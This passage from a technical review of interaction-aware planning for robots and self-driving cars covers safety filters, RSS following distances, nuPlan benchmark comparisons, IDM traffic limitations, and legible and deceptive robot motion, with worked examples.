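| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, adaptive | Highway, full worst case | Highway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
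| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither filter allowed a collision. When Tian and colleagues removed the estimate of β, the robot relied completely on the game model and collided with the driver who ignored it in 25% of encounters. When they kept β but removed the game, the model couldn't explain drivers who reacted to the robot, so confidence in the model stayed low and the filter intervened about as often as the full worst-case version.

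This is good evidence that the filter needs both parts, but weaker evidence that it is safe. The adaptive filter had no collisions in 120 encounters, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 2.5%. The driver who ignored the robot also never changed controls, which made the mismatch easy to detect. A driver who slows to read a sign looks like a follower, so the filter may narrow its range just before the driver speeds up again.

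Tian and colleagues also applied the filters to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive filter classified some of the states the drivers entered as unsafe, though less often than the full worst-case filter did. Even a filter given the range of the other driver's next actions was stricter than the drivers were. Such a filter would therefore stop a robot from making some manoeuvres that people make.

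### Setting limits on what the robot may expect

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) fixes its assumptions about other drivers in advance instead of inferring them from each driver. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driving-systems company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that no car can rule out every collision, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS is instead meant to ensure that the robot never causes a collision and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It turns the legal duty of care into rules for matters such as following distance, cutting in and right of way.

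The following-distance rule covers the case where the car in front brakes hard and the car behind takes time to respond. The minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + ρ*a*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car's speed is *v*₁ and the front car's is *v*₂. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* during the response time ρ, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*.

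Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a weakest braking of 4 and a hardest braking of 8. The gap is then

5 + 0.25 + 15.125 − 6.25 = 14.1 metres

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to confirm that the model rules out collisions along the direction of travel.

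The proof applies only when its assumptions are true. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops 1.25 metres sooner. A rear car that kept the minimum gap and braked only as hard as the rule requires could then hit it. Making *B* infinite would remove this assumption, but the robot would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still. The gap in the example would grow to 20.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says the resulting line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

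RSS allows the robot to influence people. Its designers argue that a car forbidden to affect anyone else could change lanes only where no other driver had to adjust. But the formula also shows how much the robot requires of the driver behind when it cuts in. If that driver needs a full second to respond, the safe gap in the example rises to 22.8 metres. A robot that cuts in closer relies on the driver to react faster or brake harder than the rule assumes.

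A distracted driver may take much longer than a second to react. Under RSS, the driver can be found at fault for the resulting collision, but people in both cars may still be hurt.

### Influencing people only with a way out

In a reach-avoid game, the robot tries to reach a target while keeping a way to avoid collision, and an imagined opponent tries to stop it. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) restricts the opponent to actions that are likely under a robot-conditioned prediction. If giving way and carrying on are both reasonably probable, the opponent can do either, so the robot has to prepare for both. The game also includes the robot's changing belief, so the robot can plan for what it will learn, as in contingency planning.

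They tested their method, SLIDE, in a simulation where a robot arm and a human arm reach for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person prefers to reach for a different type of object than the robot does, so the robot can make the person switch to a mug by reaching for a bottle. The results below come from 1,000 trials of each method.

| Method | Collisions | Completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
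| No safety controller | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Worst-case opponent | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Prediction independent of the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was clearly faster, and the difference of four or five collisions per 1,000 trials could be due to chance. Its collision rate was 1.8% with a person who never changed goals. The rate doubled to 3.8% with a person who always went for the object the robot seemed to want, because the opponent in training hadn't been allowed to act that way.

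Conditioning the prediction on the robot's plan narrowed the opponent's actions least when influence mattered most, around the moments when the person changed goal. In one direction of control, the conditioned prediction allowed the opponent an average of 7.8 out of a possible range of 20, compared with 12.3 for the unconditioned one. Around goal changes, the figures were 12.7 and 13.8. This is reassuring because a wrong prediction would do most harm then.

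All the people in these trials were simulated, and the predictor learned from synthetic data. A predictor trained on recorded traffic could overestimate how likely people are to give way, and the game would then exclude actions the robot needs to guard against. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case controller when predictions are poor.

### Guarantees when people react to the robot

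Neural networks now approximate many of these safety calculations because exact methods can't handle so many variables. The approximation loses the mathematical guarantee, which is one reason even the worst-case controller in the tabletop task had some collisions. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) provides a statistical guarantee instead, by testing the filter in simulation from randomly chosen starting states. For example, 459 consecutive runs without a collision give 99% confidence that the collision rate from such states is below 1%.

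Hu's example is a car approaching someone who may be on foot or riding a Segway. In one direction, the car guards against speeds of up to 2 metres per second for a pedestrian and 8 for a rider. When the car gives either possibility a probability below 20%, it stops guarding against that one. If it wrongly rules out the Segway, it isn't guarding against a rider approaching at 6 metres per second. In the simulation, an adversary learned to move so that the car couldn't tell which it was facing.

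Under a standard test, such failures shrink the set of permitted states everywhere. Hu instead certifies and uses the filter only where the car's inference is likely to be reliable, which gave the simulated car considerably more freedom. The guarantee still covers only the kinds of people and starting states in the simulation.

Real data would help, but it is harder to use because people react to the robot. Conformal prediction, the statistical method behind Hu's test, can also set safety margins around forecasts. If 95% of past forecasts were within 60 centimetres of where people went, the robot can use 60 centimetres as its margin, provided future errors are like past ones. But if a wider margin makes the robot leave a larger gap, more drivers may cut into it. The old errors would then no longer show how wide the margin should be.

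Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, therefore recalculate the margin repeatedly as behaviour changes, and give conditions under which it settles. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds an allowance for people's reactions each time the robot's policy changes, and claims the first valid guarantees for interactive settings. The size of the allowance depends on how sensitive people's motion is to the robot's policy, so the margin will be too small if people react more strongly than the calculation assumes.

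## Does modelling influence improve driving in tests?

Interaction-aware planning depends on a model of how people react, and that model can be wrong, so the approach is worth using only if it makes the robot drive better. Researchers usually test this by running different planners through the same simulated traffic, most often in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real driving.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

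A nuPlan test puts the robot car in a recorded scene, typically for 15 seconds, and the car replans ten times a second. *Driving is a Game* sets out the scoring, which starts with a weighted average of four marks: 5 parts for keeping a safe time to collision, 5 for progress compared with the recorded driver, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. The score drops to zero if the robot leaves the road or makes less than 20% of the recorded driver's progress, and a collision that is the robot's fault halves it or reduces it to zero.

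Suppose a robot in nuPlan lets another car go first and covers only 60% of the recorded driver's distance, but gets full marks on everything else. It scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 87.5 out of 100. nuPlan therefore penalizes waiting only lightly unless the robot freezes, which can lower the score as much as a crash.

In non-reactive mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In reactive mode, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a distance from the car in front, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that pedestrians and cyclists are often uncooperative and therefore hard to model. Because a nuPlan robot can't influence pedestrians, the benchmark can't test whether modelling that influence improves driving.

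The results below come from several sets of scenes:

- Val14 has 1,118 scenes of 14 types. Most are routine, and a car can often handle them by following its lane.
- interPlan has 80 harder scenes, made by editing nuPlan recordings. The robot has to get round parked vehicles, react to jaywalkers and change lanes in dense traffic. Some papers also report its 30 lane-change scenes separately, or use the full collection of 335.
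- Test14-hard contains the scenes on which the planner PDM-Closed did worst, 20 out of every 100 of each type. PDM-Closed's low score on this set is partly a result of how the set was made.

PDM-Closed, the planner with the constant-velocity forecast, is the strongest predict-then-plan system. It chooses among fifteen candidate trajectories along its lane and can't change lanes. Its scoring function closely follows nuPlan's, which gives it an advantage on this benchmark.

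### Giving planners a perfect forecast

In 2025, Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether integrated planners, which combine prediction and planning more closely, make good use of their forecasts. They ran each planner with its own forecasts, with perfect ones and with none. In reactive traffic, the perfect forecasts showed how the IDM cars would actually respond to the planner's plan.

The three planners chosen were DTPP, GameFormer and DIPP. DTPP (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) uses tree policy planning. It generates up to 30 candidate trajectories in each of two stages, forecasts how the ten nearest road users would respond to each, and keeps the best five for the next stage. It learns its cost function jointly with the forecasting network, using inverse reinforcement learning. GameFormer, a neural network modelled on level-*k* reasoning, forecasts everyone's motion together, then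 revises each forecast in response to the others. DIPP forecasts everyone's motion along with a rough plan for the robot, then improves the plan while holding the forecast fixed.

The table gives scores in reactive traffic.

| Planner | Val14: own forecast | Perfect | None | interPlan: own forecast | Perfect | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.28 | – | 40.33 | 41.88 | – | 30.63 |
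| DTPP | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| GameFormer | 34.98 | 34.82 | 26.71 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |
| DIPP | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

PDM-Closed can't be tested with a perfect forecast in reactive traffic because the other cars' motion depends on the plan it hasn't yet chosen. In non-reactive traffic, a perfect forecast raised its Val14 score only from 92.84 to 93.80.

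Planners usually did much worse without a forecast, but a perfect forecast hardly helped on Val14 and made them worse on interPlan. With perfect forecasts on interPlan, DTPP had significantly fewer collisions and kept a safer time to collision. Its total score still fell by 12 points, so it must have lost more on other parts of the score.

One possible reason is that DTPP learned its cost function from its own network's forecasts, and the function may have worked poorly with perfect forecasts because they were unlike the ones used in training. Distelzweig and colleagues reject a mismatch between simulated and real traffic as the explanation, because recorded futures didn't help either. That result doesn't rule out a mismatch between a planner's usual forecasts and perfect ones.

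The result is weaker evidence about modelling influence than it may seem. The paper classifies DIPP as a predict-then-plan system and GameFormer as a form of joint optimisation. Only DTPP forecasts a separate response to each candidate plan. Its scores also vary widely between papers. On reactive Val14, it scores 68.23 in this paper and 85.91 in a later comparison. That difference is much larger than the one perfect forecasts made.

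### Whether driving networks use what they predict

Researchers can also look for predictions inside a network. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines one network that imitates human drivers, one trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, the traffic forecaster used in INTERACT. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to test whether a network's internal activity encoded where a nearby car would be one to four seconds later.

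In the imitating network, the signal for the other car in a collision was weak until about a second before impact, too late to avoid it. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to study. When the researchers removed all the other cars, the networks they tested made less progress and left the road more often. An empty road should be easier, so the networks had probably learned to use other cars as cues for how to drive.

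The researchers then altered a network's internal prediction for one car, either moving the predicted car into the robot's path or correcting a mistaken prediction. The plan the probe read from the network changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating network, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning network and 40 of 64 for SMART. Corrections often improved the plan, but only 34 of the 181 cases were corrections. The researchers measured plans inside the network, not the driving that would have followed.

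These results make it unlikely that driving networks plan without using their predictions. The corrections may have helped more than the perfect forecasts because Jeon and colleagues inserted them in the form that the network itself uses, whereas the forecasts came from outside the network.

### Better candidates instead of better forecasts

Distelzweig and colleagues found a larger problem in the plans the robot had to choose from. A forecast can't help the robot choose a manoeuvre that isn't among them. In one scene, the robot had to cross several lanes to reach its goal, and none of the learned planners they showed proposed a lane change. When they took fifteen candidates from each planner and let PDM-Closed's scoring function choose, GameFormer's candidates scored 3.95 on interPlan and PDM-Closed's scored 41.88.

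Their remedy, SPDM, adds smooth paths into the other lanes on the route and keeps the constant-velocity forecast. With 60 candidates, it scored 63.66 on interPlan, about 50% higher than PDM-Closed, and less than one point lower than PDM-Closed on Val14. Giving PDM-Closed 60 candidates in its own lane raised its interPlan score only to 42.96.

A predict-then-plan system beat all the integrated planners in the study by adding manoeuvres. This shows that the integrated planners' lack of good candidate manoeuvres was a more basic fault than their forecasts. Because none of them had good candidates, the study doesn't show whether modelling influence would help a planner that did.

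SPDM also makes a small assumption about influence. When it generates a path into the next lane, it considers the car that will be in front and ignores those coming up behind. *Driving is a Game* explains that a robot can affect the cars behind it, and that considering them all would rule out almost every lane change in dense traffic. SPDM then scores the paths against a forecast in which nobody reacts to the robot.

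### BIBeR

The planner in *Driving is a Game*, called BIBeR, starts from SPDM's candidates and adds a model of influence. It works as follows:

1. SPDM generates 128 candidate paths for the robot, each four seconds long. They all start with equal weight.
2. A neural network forecasts five possible paths for each surrounding vehicle, with probabilities, without considering the robot's plan.
3. The robot raises the weight of candidates that make progress, are comfortable and avoid the others' likely paths.
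4. Each other vehicle in turn lowers the weight of its paths that come too close to the robot's or another vehicle's likely paths.
5. The planner repeats the last two steps ten times, and the robot follows its most heavily weighted path.

Each update multiplies a path's weight by exp(*cR*), where *R* is the path's reward and *c* is the robot's confidence in its model of that vehicle. The robot estimates *c* with Bayes' rule, by comparing the vehicle's recent motion with the updated and original forecasts. If *c* is near zero, the weights hardly change, and BIBeR becomes a predict-then-plan system that plans around the original forecast.

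Suppose the original forecast gives a driver a 70% chance of keeping speed and a 30% chance of braking, and that keeping speed carries a penalty of 1.5 in each round because the robot is merging. At full confidence (*c* = 1), one round reduces the chance of keeping speed to 34%, whereas at *c* = 0.1 one round reduces it only to 67%. After ten rounds at full confidence, the chance is less than one in a million. Repeated updates can therefore turn an uncertain forecast into near certainty that the driver will yield.

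Two other features of BIBeR favour the robot. BIBeR calculates progress and comfort only for the robot, so it doesn't count what a modelled driver loses in either by giving way. Only the original forecast represents the driver's wish to keep going. The robot also updates first, which tends to make the others adapt to it. When the researchers made the robot update last, BIBeR behaved more like predict-then-plan and its score dropped significantly.

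On the 30 lane-change scenes, BIBeR scored 70.03 and SPDM 63.40, a reported gain of 11%. For this test, the researchers replaced the IDM cars with cars driven by SMART, which learned from recordings of people. Both planners choose from SPDM's manoeuvres, so this is a much fairer test of modelling influence than a comparison with PDM-Closed.

The gain came from safety. BIBeR kept a safe time to collision in 26 of the 30 scenes, compared with 20 for SPDM, but it made slightly less progress and drove less comfortably. Improved safety is an unexpected benefit for a method meant to make robots less hesitant, and 30 scenes is a small sample. On Val14, which has more routine scenes with the same kind of traffic, BIBeR scored 87.36, below SPDM's 88.53.

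### INTERACT and HYPE

INTERACT has the best lane-change score so far when the other cars follow IDM. This 2026 planner forecasts a response to each of five manoeuvres and then refines the manoeuvres. The table compares it with three other planners, using scores from Distelzweig and colleagues and from the two earlier papers on SPDM and BIBeR. BIBeR-CV is a version of BIBeR that first removes candidates that look unsafe under a constant-velocity forecast.

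| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan (80 scenes) | Lane changes (30 scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.12 | 75.19 | 41.88 | 61.55 |
| SPDM | 92.72 | 80.75 | 63.66 | 84.07 |
| BIBeR-CV | 92.75 | 83.00 | 60.05 | 84.53 |
| INTERACT | 93.18 | 85.28 | 58.29 | 89.07 |

On the 80 interPlan scenes, SPDM scores higher than both interaction-aware planners, though its score comes from a separate paper and its settings may have differed. The highest interPlan score that Distelzweig and colleagues list is 70.87, for TerraZero, which learned to drive by self-play and makes no explicit forecast. On the full set of 335 scenes, INTERACT scores higher than TerraZero, 79.11 to 71.31.

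INTERACT beats PDM-Closed by 27.5 points on lane changes, but most of that lead doesn't come from modelling influence. The researchers changed only the planner's forecast and measured the effect. A learned forecast that didn't depend on the robot's plan lowered the score by 4.36 points, mainly because the robot made less progress. A constant-velocity forecast lowered it by 3.79 points. With the constant-velocity forecast, INTERACT would still score about 85.3, well above PDM-Closed and slightly above BIBeR-CV.

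On Test14-hard, ignoring the robot's plan raised the score by only 0.14. Modelling the robot's influence helps in scenes where the robot needs someone to make room, as expected from theory. But a single scene can change a 30-scene average by up to 3.3 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

*HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner in which a neural network proposes three trajectories for the robot. For each one, another network forecasts which parts of the road other people will occupy, and a search then adjusts the trajectory to avoid those parts. The paper tests the planner on 200 nuPlan scenes with moving traffic. The scores below are for reactive mode, on the 0-to-100 scale.

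| Planner | Score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| HYPE | 91.27 | 1 |
| HYPE, with forecasts that ignore the robot's plan | 90.36 | 3 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.50 | 3 |
| DTPP | 89.78 | 5 |

The table gives the paper's collision rates as numbers of scenes. HYPE had the lowest collision rate, which Yu and colleagues emphasise, but a difference of two scenes in 200 could easily be chance, and PDM-Closed had the higher overall score. In non-reactive traffic, HYPE had four collisions whether or not its forecasts considered the robot's plan. This fits the idea that modelling reactions helps only when other drivers can react, though these numbers are also small. INTERACT later scored 94.65 on what appears to be the same kind of 200-scene test.

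### Who drives the other cars

All the scores in the last two tables depend on IDM cars. IDM sets a car's acceleration to

*a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

where *v* is its speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the car in front and *s*\* the gap it wants. The constant *a* limits its acceleration, and δ controls how it eases off near the target speed. At its target speed, a car with half the gap it wants brakes at 4*a*.

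An IDM driver reacts only to what is in front of it. While the robot is still edging towards the lane, the driver does not slow down for it. Once the robot is in the lane, the driver always brakes, and brakes harder the closer the robot has cut in. In the merge game, this driver always yields to a car that goes. IDM drivers are therefore a poor test of whether a planner can tell who will yield, and a planner does better against them by assuming that everyone will.

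*Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) also notes that IDM can make surrounding vehicles behave unnaturally. According to *CaRL* (2025), planners that imitate people get reasonably good scores of 85 to 90 on Val14 among replayed cars, but have difficulty among IDM cars.

Replacing IDM with SMART lowered most planners' scores on the 30 lane-change scenes, including all five below, and changed their ranking. GameFormer was one of two exceptions. Its score rose from 30.49 to 37.98.

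| Planner | IDM cars | SMART cars |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 61.55 | 54.06 |
| DTPP | 67.88 | 45.94 |
| SPDM | 84.07 | 63.40 |
| BIBeR | 81.17 | 70.03 |
| BIBeR-CV | 84.53 | 66.04 |

DTPP beats PDM-Closed when the other cars follow IDM but loses to it when they follow SMART. BIBeR beats SPDM among SMART cars but scores about 3 points lower among IDM cars. *Driving is a Game* attributes the lower score to BIBeR's forecasting network, which learned from human drivers and can't reliably predict cars that follow IDM. If so, IDM tests understate the value of a good model of human reactions. They may also overstate the value of bold driving, since IDM drivers always brake.

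Another benchmark, *nuPlan-R* (2025), replaces IDM with a diffusion model trained to generate traffic. The learned cars can adjust their path to avoid a conflict, which IDM cars can't. On a random set of scenes, a replay of the human driver's recorded motion scored 75.86 among IDM cars and 94.25 among the learned ones. PDM-Closed scored 91.64 among IDM cars on the same scenes, far above the human replay, so the IDM benchmark is probably measuring how well a planner suits IDM traffic as well as how well it drives.

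The learned traffic models also produce different planner rankings. On Test14-hard, the diffusion model lowered PDM-Closed's score from 75.19 to 67.33 and raised the score of PlanTF, a planner that imitates people, from 60.34 to 73.41, which put PlanTF ahead. With SMART traffic, PlanTF's score fell to 57.50 and PDM-Closed stayed well ahead at 73.99. Using learned traffic is sensible, but it can't show which planner is better until someone establishes which model reacts more like people.

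INTERACT hasn't been tested in the same way as BIBeR, and a test in SMART traffic might not be fair. INTERACT uses SMART to forecast, so it would have a nearly perfect model of the drivers around it. A fair test would need traffic generated by a model that isn't part of the planner.

The papers on BIBeR, HYPE and INTERACT report results only from simulation and recorded traffic. Their planners would also need to run faster on a road, because other drivers, unlike a simulator, can't wait for the next plan. BIBeR's current code can't produce ten plans a second. HYPE takes about 0.66 seconds for each plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nine metres. INTERACT's reported times add up to about 0.24 seconds, even with all five manoeuvres processed in parallel.

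## How can a robot's motion tell people what it will do?

The IDM drivers in nuPlan brake only once the robot is in front of them. People also act on what they expect a robot to do next, which they infer partly from its motion. The 2016 best-response planner leaves out this inference because it assumes the driver already knows the robot's plan. A planner without that assumption can choose the robot's motion partly for what people will infer from it.

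### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early.

Both definitions use a cost *C* that the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path. The most predictable trajectory to a goal *G* is the one with the lowest cost:

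minimise over *r*: *C*(*r*), where *r* ends at *G*

For legibility, the observer reasons in the other direction, from the motion to the goal. Suppose the robot started at *S* and has reached *Q*, and write *V*(*Q*, *G*) for the lowest cost of getting from *Q* to *G*. An observer who treats the robot as noisily rational gives each goal the probability

P(*G* | motion so far) ∝ P(*G*) · exp(−β[*C*(*S* to *Q*) + *V*(*Q*, *G*) − *V*(*S*, *G*)])

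P(*G*) is the probability the observer gave the goal at the start. The part in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching *G* by the robot's route instead of directly, so goals that would make the route a long detour become unlikely. The most legible trajectory gives the true goal *G*\* the highest average probability:

maximise over *r*: ∫ P(*G*\* | motion up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

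The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the start. One choice is *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the whole motion.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for (1, 6), but an observer thinks (−1, 6) is an equally likely goal. The observer judges paths by their length, with β = 1. Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 3), the robot has made no detour if its goal is (1, 6) and a detour of 0.31 if its goal is (−1, 6), so the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.58. If the robot goes through (1, 3) instead, its path is 0.08 longer, but the detour for the other goal grows to 0.69. The probability of the true goal rises to 0.65.

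The two aims conflict here because the straight path to one goal is also a nearly straight path towards the other. The closer together the goals are, the further the robot has to depart from the expected path to show which one it is heading for. The aims don't always conflict. For example, if a robot is heading for the middle one of three goals, the direct path is also the most legible, since veering to either side would suggest another goal.

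### Why exaggeration needs a limit

In the two-goal model, moving further to the side always raises the probability of the true goal, which approaches 0.88 as the path becomes longer without limit. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa prove a similar result for a cost based on squared speed, where maximising legibility can make the motion arbitrarily unpredictable.

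A real observer would eventually decide that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) represents this with an extra hypothesis that none of the observer's explanations is right. This hypothesis gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood. The last two columns below add such a hypothesis to the example, with a weight of 0.05, compared with the weight of 1 that each goal would have if the robot went straight to it.

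| Robot goes through | Extra path length | True goal, two hypotheses | True goal, three hypotheses | "Neither goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3) | 0 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| (1, 3) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| (2, 3) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| (4, 3) | 3.16 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

With the third hypothesis, a moderate detour works best, and a very long one is less informative than going straight. Dragan and Srinivasa solve this by capping the cost *C*(*r*), so the planner searches for the most legible trajectory among those that are still reasonably predictable.

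### The original experiments

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants imagined how the character would reach a known goal, then rated how well each video matched what they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

On average, participants rated the predictable trajectory 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale. This difference held for the dot but not for HERB. The paper also reports it for the human, but the printed p-value of 0.28 doesn't support that unless it is a misprint. In the second task, wrong guesses scored zero and earlier correct guesses scored higher. The legible trajectory averaged 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

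HERB's result shows how much depends on the assumed cost function. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each imagined a different trajectory. One thought HERB's large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. A robot can't reliably be predictable, or exaggerate its motion by the right amount, without an accurate model of what a particular person expects.

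A second experiment tested the cap, using the dot and seven trajectories. Among 297 people, legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off, with no significant drop even at 320. But many people had stopped the video very early, so the score was a poor measure of legibility in the middle of the motion. The researchers then showed 90 more people the first half of three of the trajectories. These people were right more often, and more confident, with a cap of 40 than with the direct path or a cap of 320. With the cap at 320, they were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal, as the three-hypothesis model predicts.

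### Working beside a legible robot

Watching a video is easier than working with a robot, because the viewer has nothing else to do. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one in order to collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

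When the cups the robot might be reaching for were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. Seventeen of the 18 people were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because the predictable motion was already clear.

Total task time didn't differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some participants guessed the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version, but their ratings of trust, safety and fluency weren't significantly higher than for the predictable one. Functional motion did much worse than both, though the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible examples of it.

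Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, contrary to the theory. When 16 other people watched videos without having to infer the goal, about 70% chose the predictable motion as the one they had expected. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who find a motion useful come to think of it as natural. Asking people whether a robot moved as expected may therefore measure how easy the robot was to work with.

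### Choosing a side in a hallway

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor can usually tell that it is going to the other end, but they also need to know which side it will pass on. If neither commits to a side, the two can end up in the reciprocal dance, repeatedly moving into each other's way.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared several signals in a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people walked back and forth placing stickers at each end while a robot came the other way at up to about 0.33 metres per second. All five versions of the robot used receding-horizon planning and looked three seconds ahead:

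- The destination version made its end of the hallway clear, which meant keeping close to a straight line.
- The fixed-side version signalled left or right, chosen at random before the trial.
- The adaptive version predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other one.
- Social Momentum, an earlier method, exaggerated whichever passing side was already emerging from both agents' motion.
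- The plain version had no signalling term.

| Version | Competence (1 to 9) | Discomfort (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Plain | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |

Participants rated Social Momentum and the adaptive version as significantly more competent than the other three. They also changed speed less abruptly with all three side-signalling versions than with the plain or destination versions. Signalling the destination did not help, and participants complained that this robot took their path.

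It is less clear that the benefit came from communication. Participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between versions. The question's wording may have made them think of the robot's destination. But a robot that moves aside early also leaves people more room, which would make their walking smoother even if they inferred nothing from its motion. Comparing it with a robot that left the same space without signalling early would help separate the two explanations.

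People in corridors often look at their phones. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a parameter that works like a lower β. In the two-goal example, an observer with β = 0.5 who watches the detour through (1, 3) gives the true goal a probability of 0.58, the same as an attentive observer watching the straight path. A distracted person therefore needs a more exaggerated path to be as confident as an attentive one. In a second study with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted participants walk smoothly, though their ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

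How clearly a robot's motion shows what it will do also depends on the observer's viewing angle. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier planners assumed the observer could always see the robot's exact position. Someone directly in front of a robot can easily see it shift sideways but may find it harder to judge a change in its speed.

### Braking early

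A pedestrian at a crossing needs to know whether an approaching car will stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres from the crossing. To stop there, it could keep its speed for 2.75 seconds and then brake at 4 metres per second squared. Until it brakes, it moves exactly like a car that isn't going to stop. It could instead start braking immediately at 1.25 metres per second squared. After two seconds it would have slowed to 7.5 metres per second, which would needlessly delay a car that was driving through.

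The early-braking car takes 8 seconds to reach the crossing instead of 5.25, but if the pedestrian understands the signal and crosses promptly, the car may not have to stop. Braking harder at first and then easing off would be equivalent to the exaggerated detour.

This example shows how the signal works in theory, but not that pedestrians will read it correctly. A car might also slow down to park or turn, and a pedestrian who considers those possibilities will be less sure that it is giving way. The hallway results don't show that pedestrians will read a car correctly either, because misreading a slow indoor robot is much less dangerous than misreading a car and stepping in front of it.

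In Sadigh's simulator study, the car backed up at an intersection. The same reasoning helps explain how this could work as a signal, since a car planning to go first would be unlikely to reverse.

### The same equations for deception

A planner that can estimate what people will infer can also mislead them. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing the robot isn't heading for its actual goal. The planner solves

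minimise over *r*: ∫ P(*G*\* | motion up to *t*) d*t*

Planning deceptive motion is the legibility problem with the sign reversed, apart from the weight on early motion. In the two-goal example, a robot heading for (1, 6) could go through (−1, 3). At that point, the observer would assign a probability of only 0.35 to its true goal. This detour adds 0.69 to the path length, compared with 0.08 for the legible one.

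Six people designed deceptive paths, and 67% of these exaggerated the motion towards the wrong goal. The optimisation produces the same strategy. In an online test with 313 people, exaggeration deceived more of them than switching between goals or staying ambiguous.

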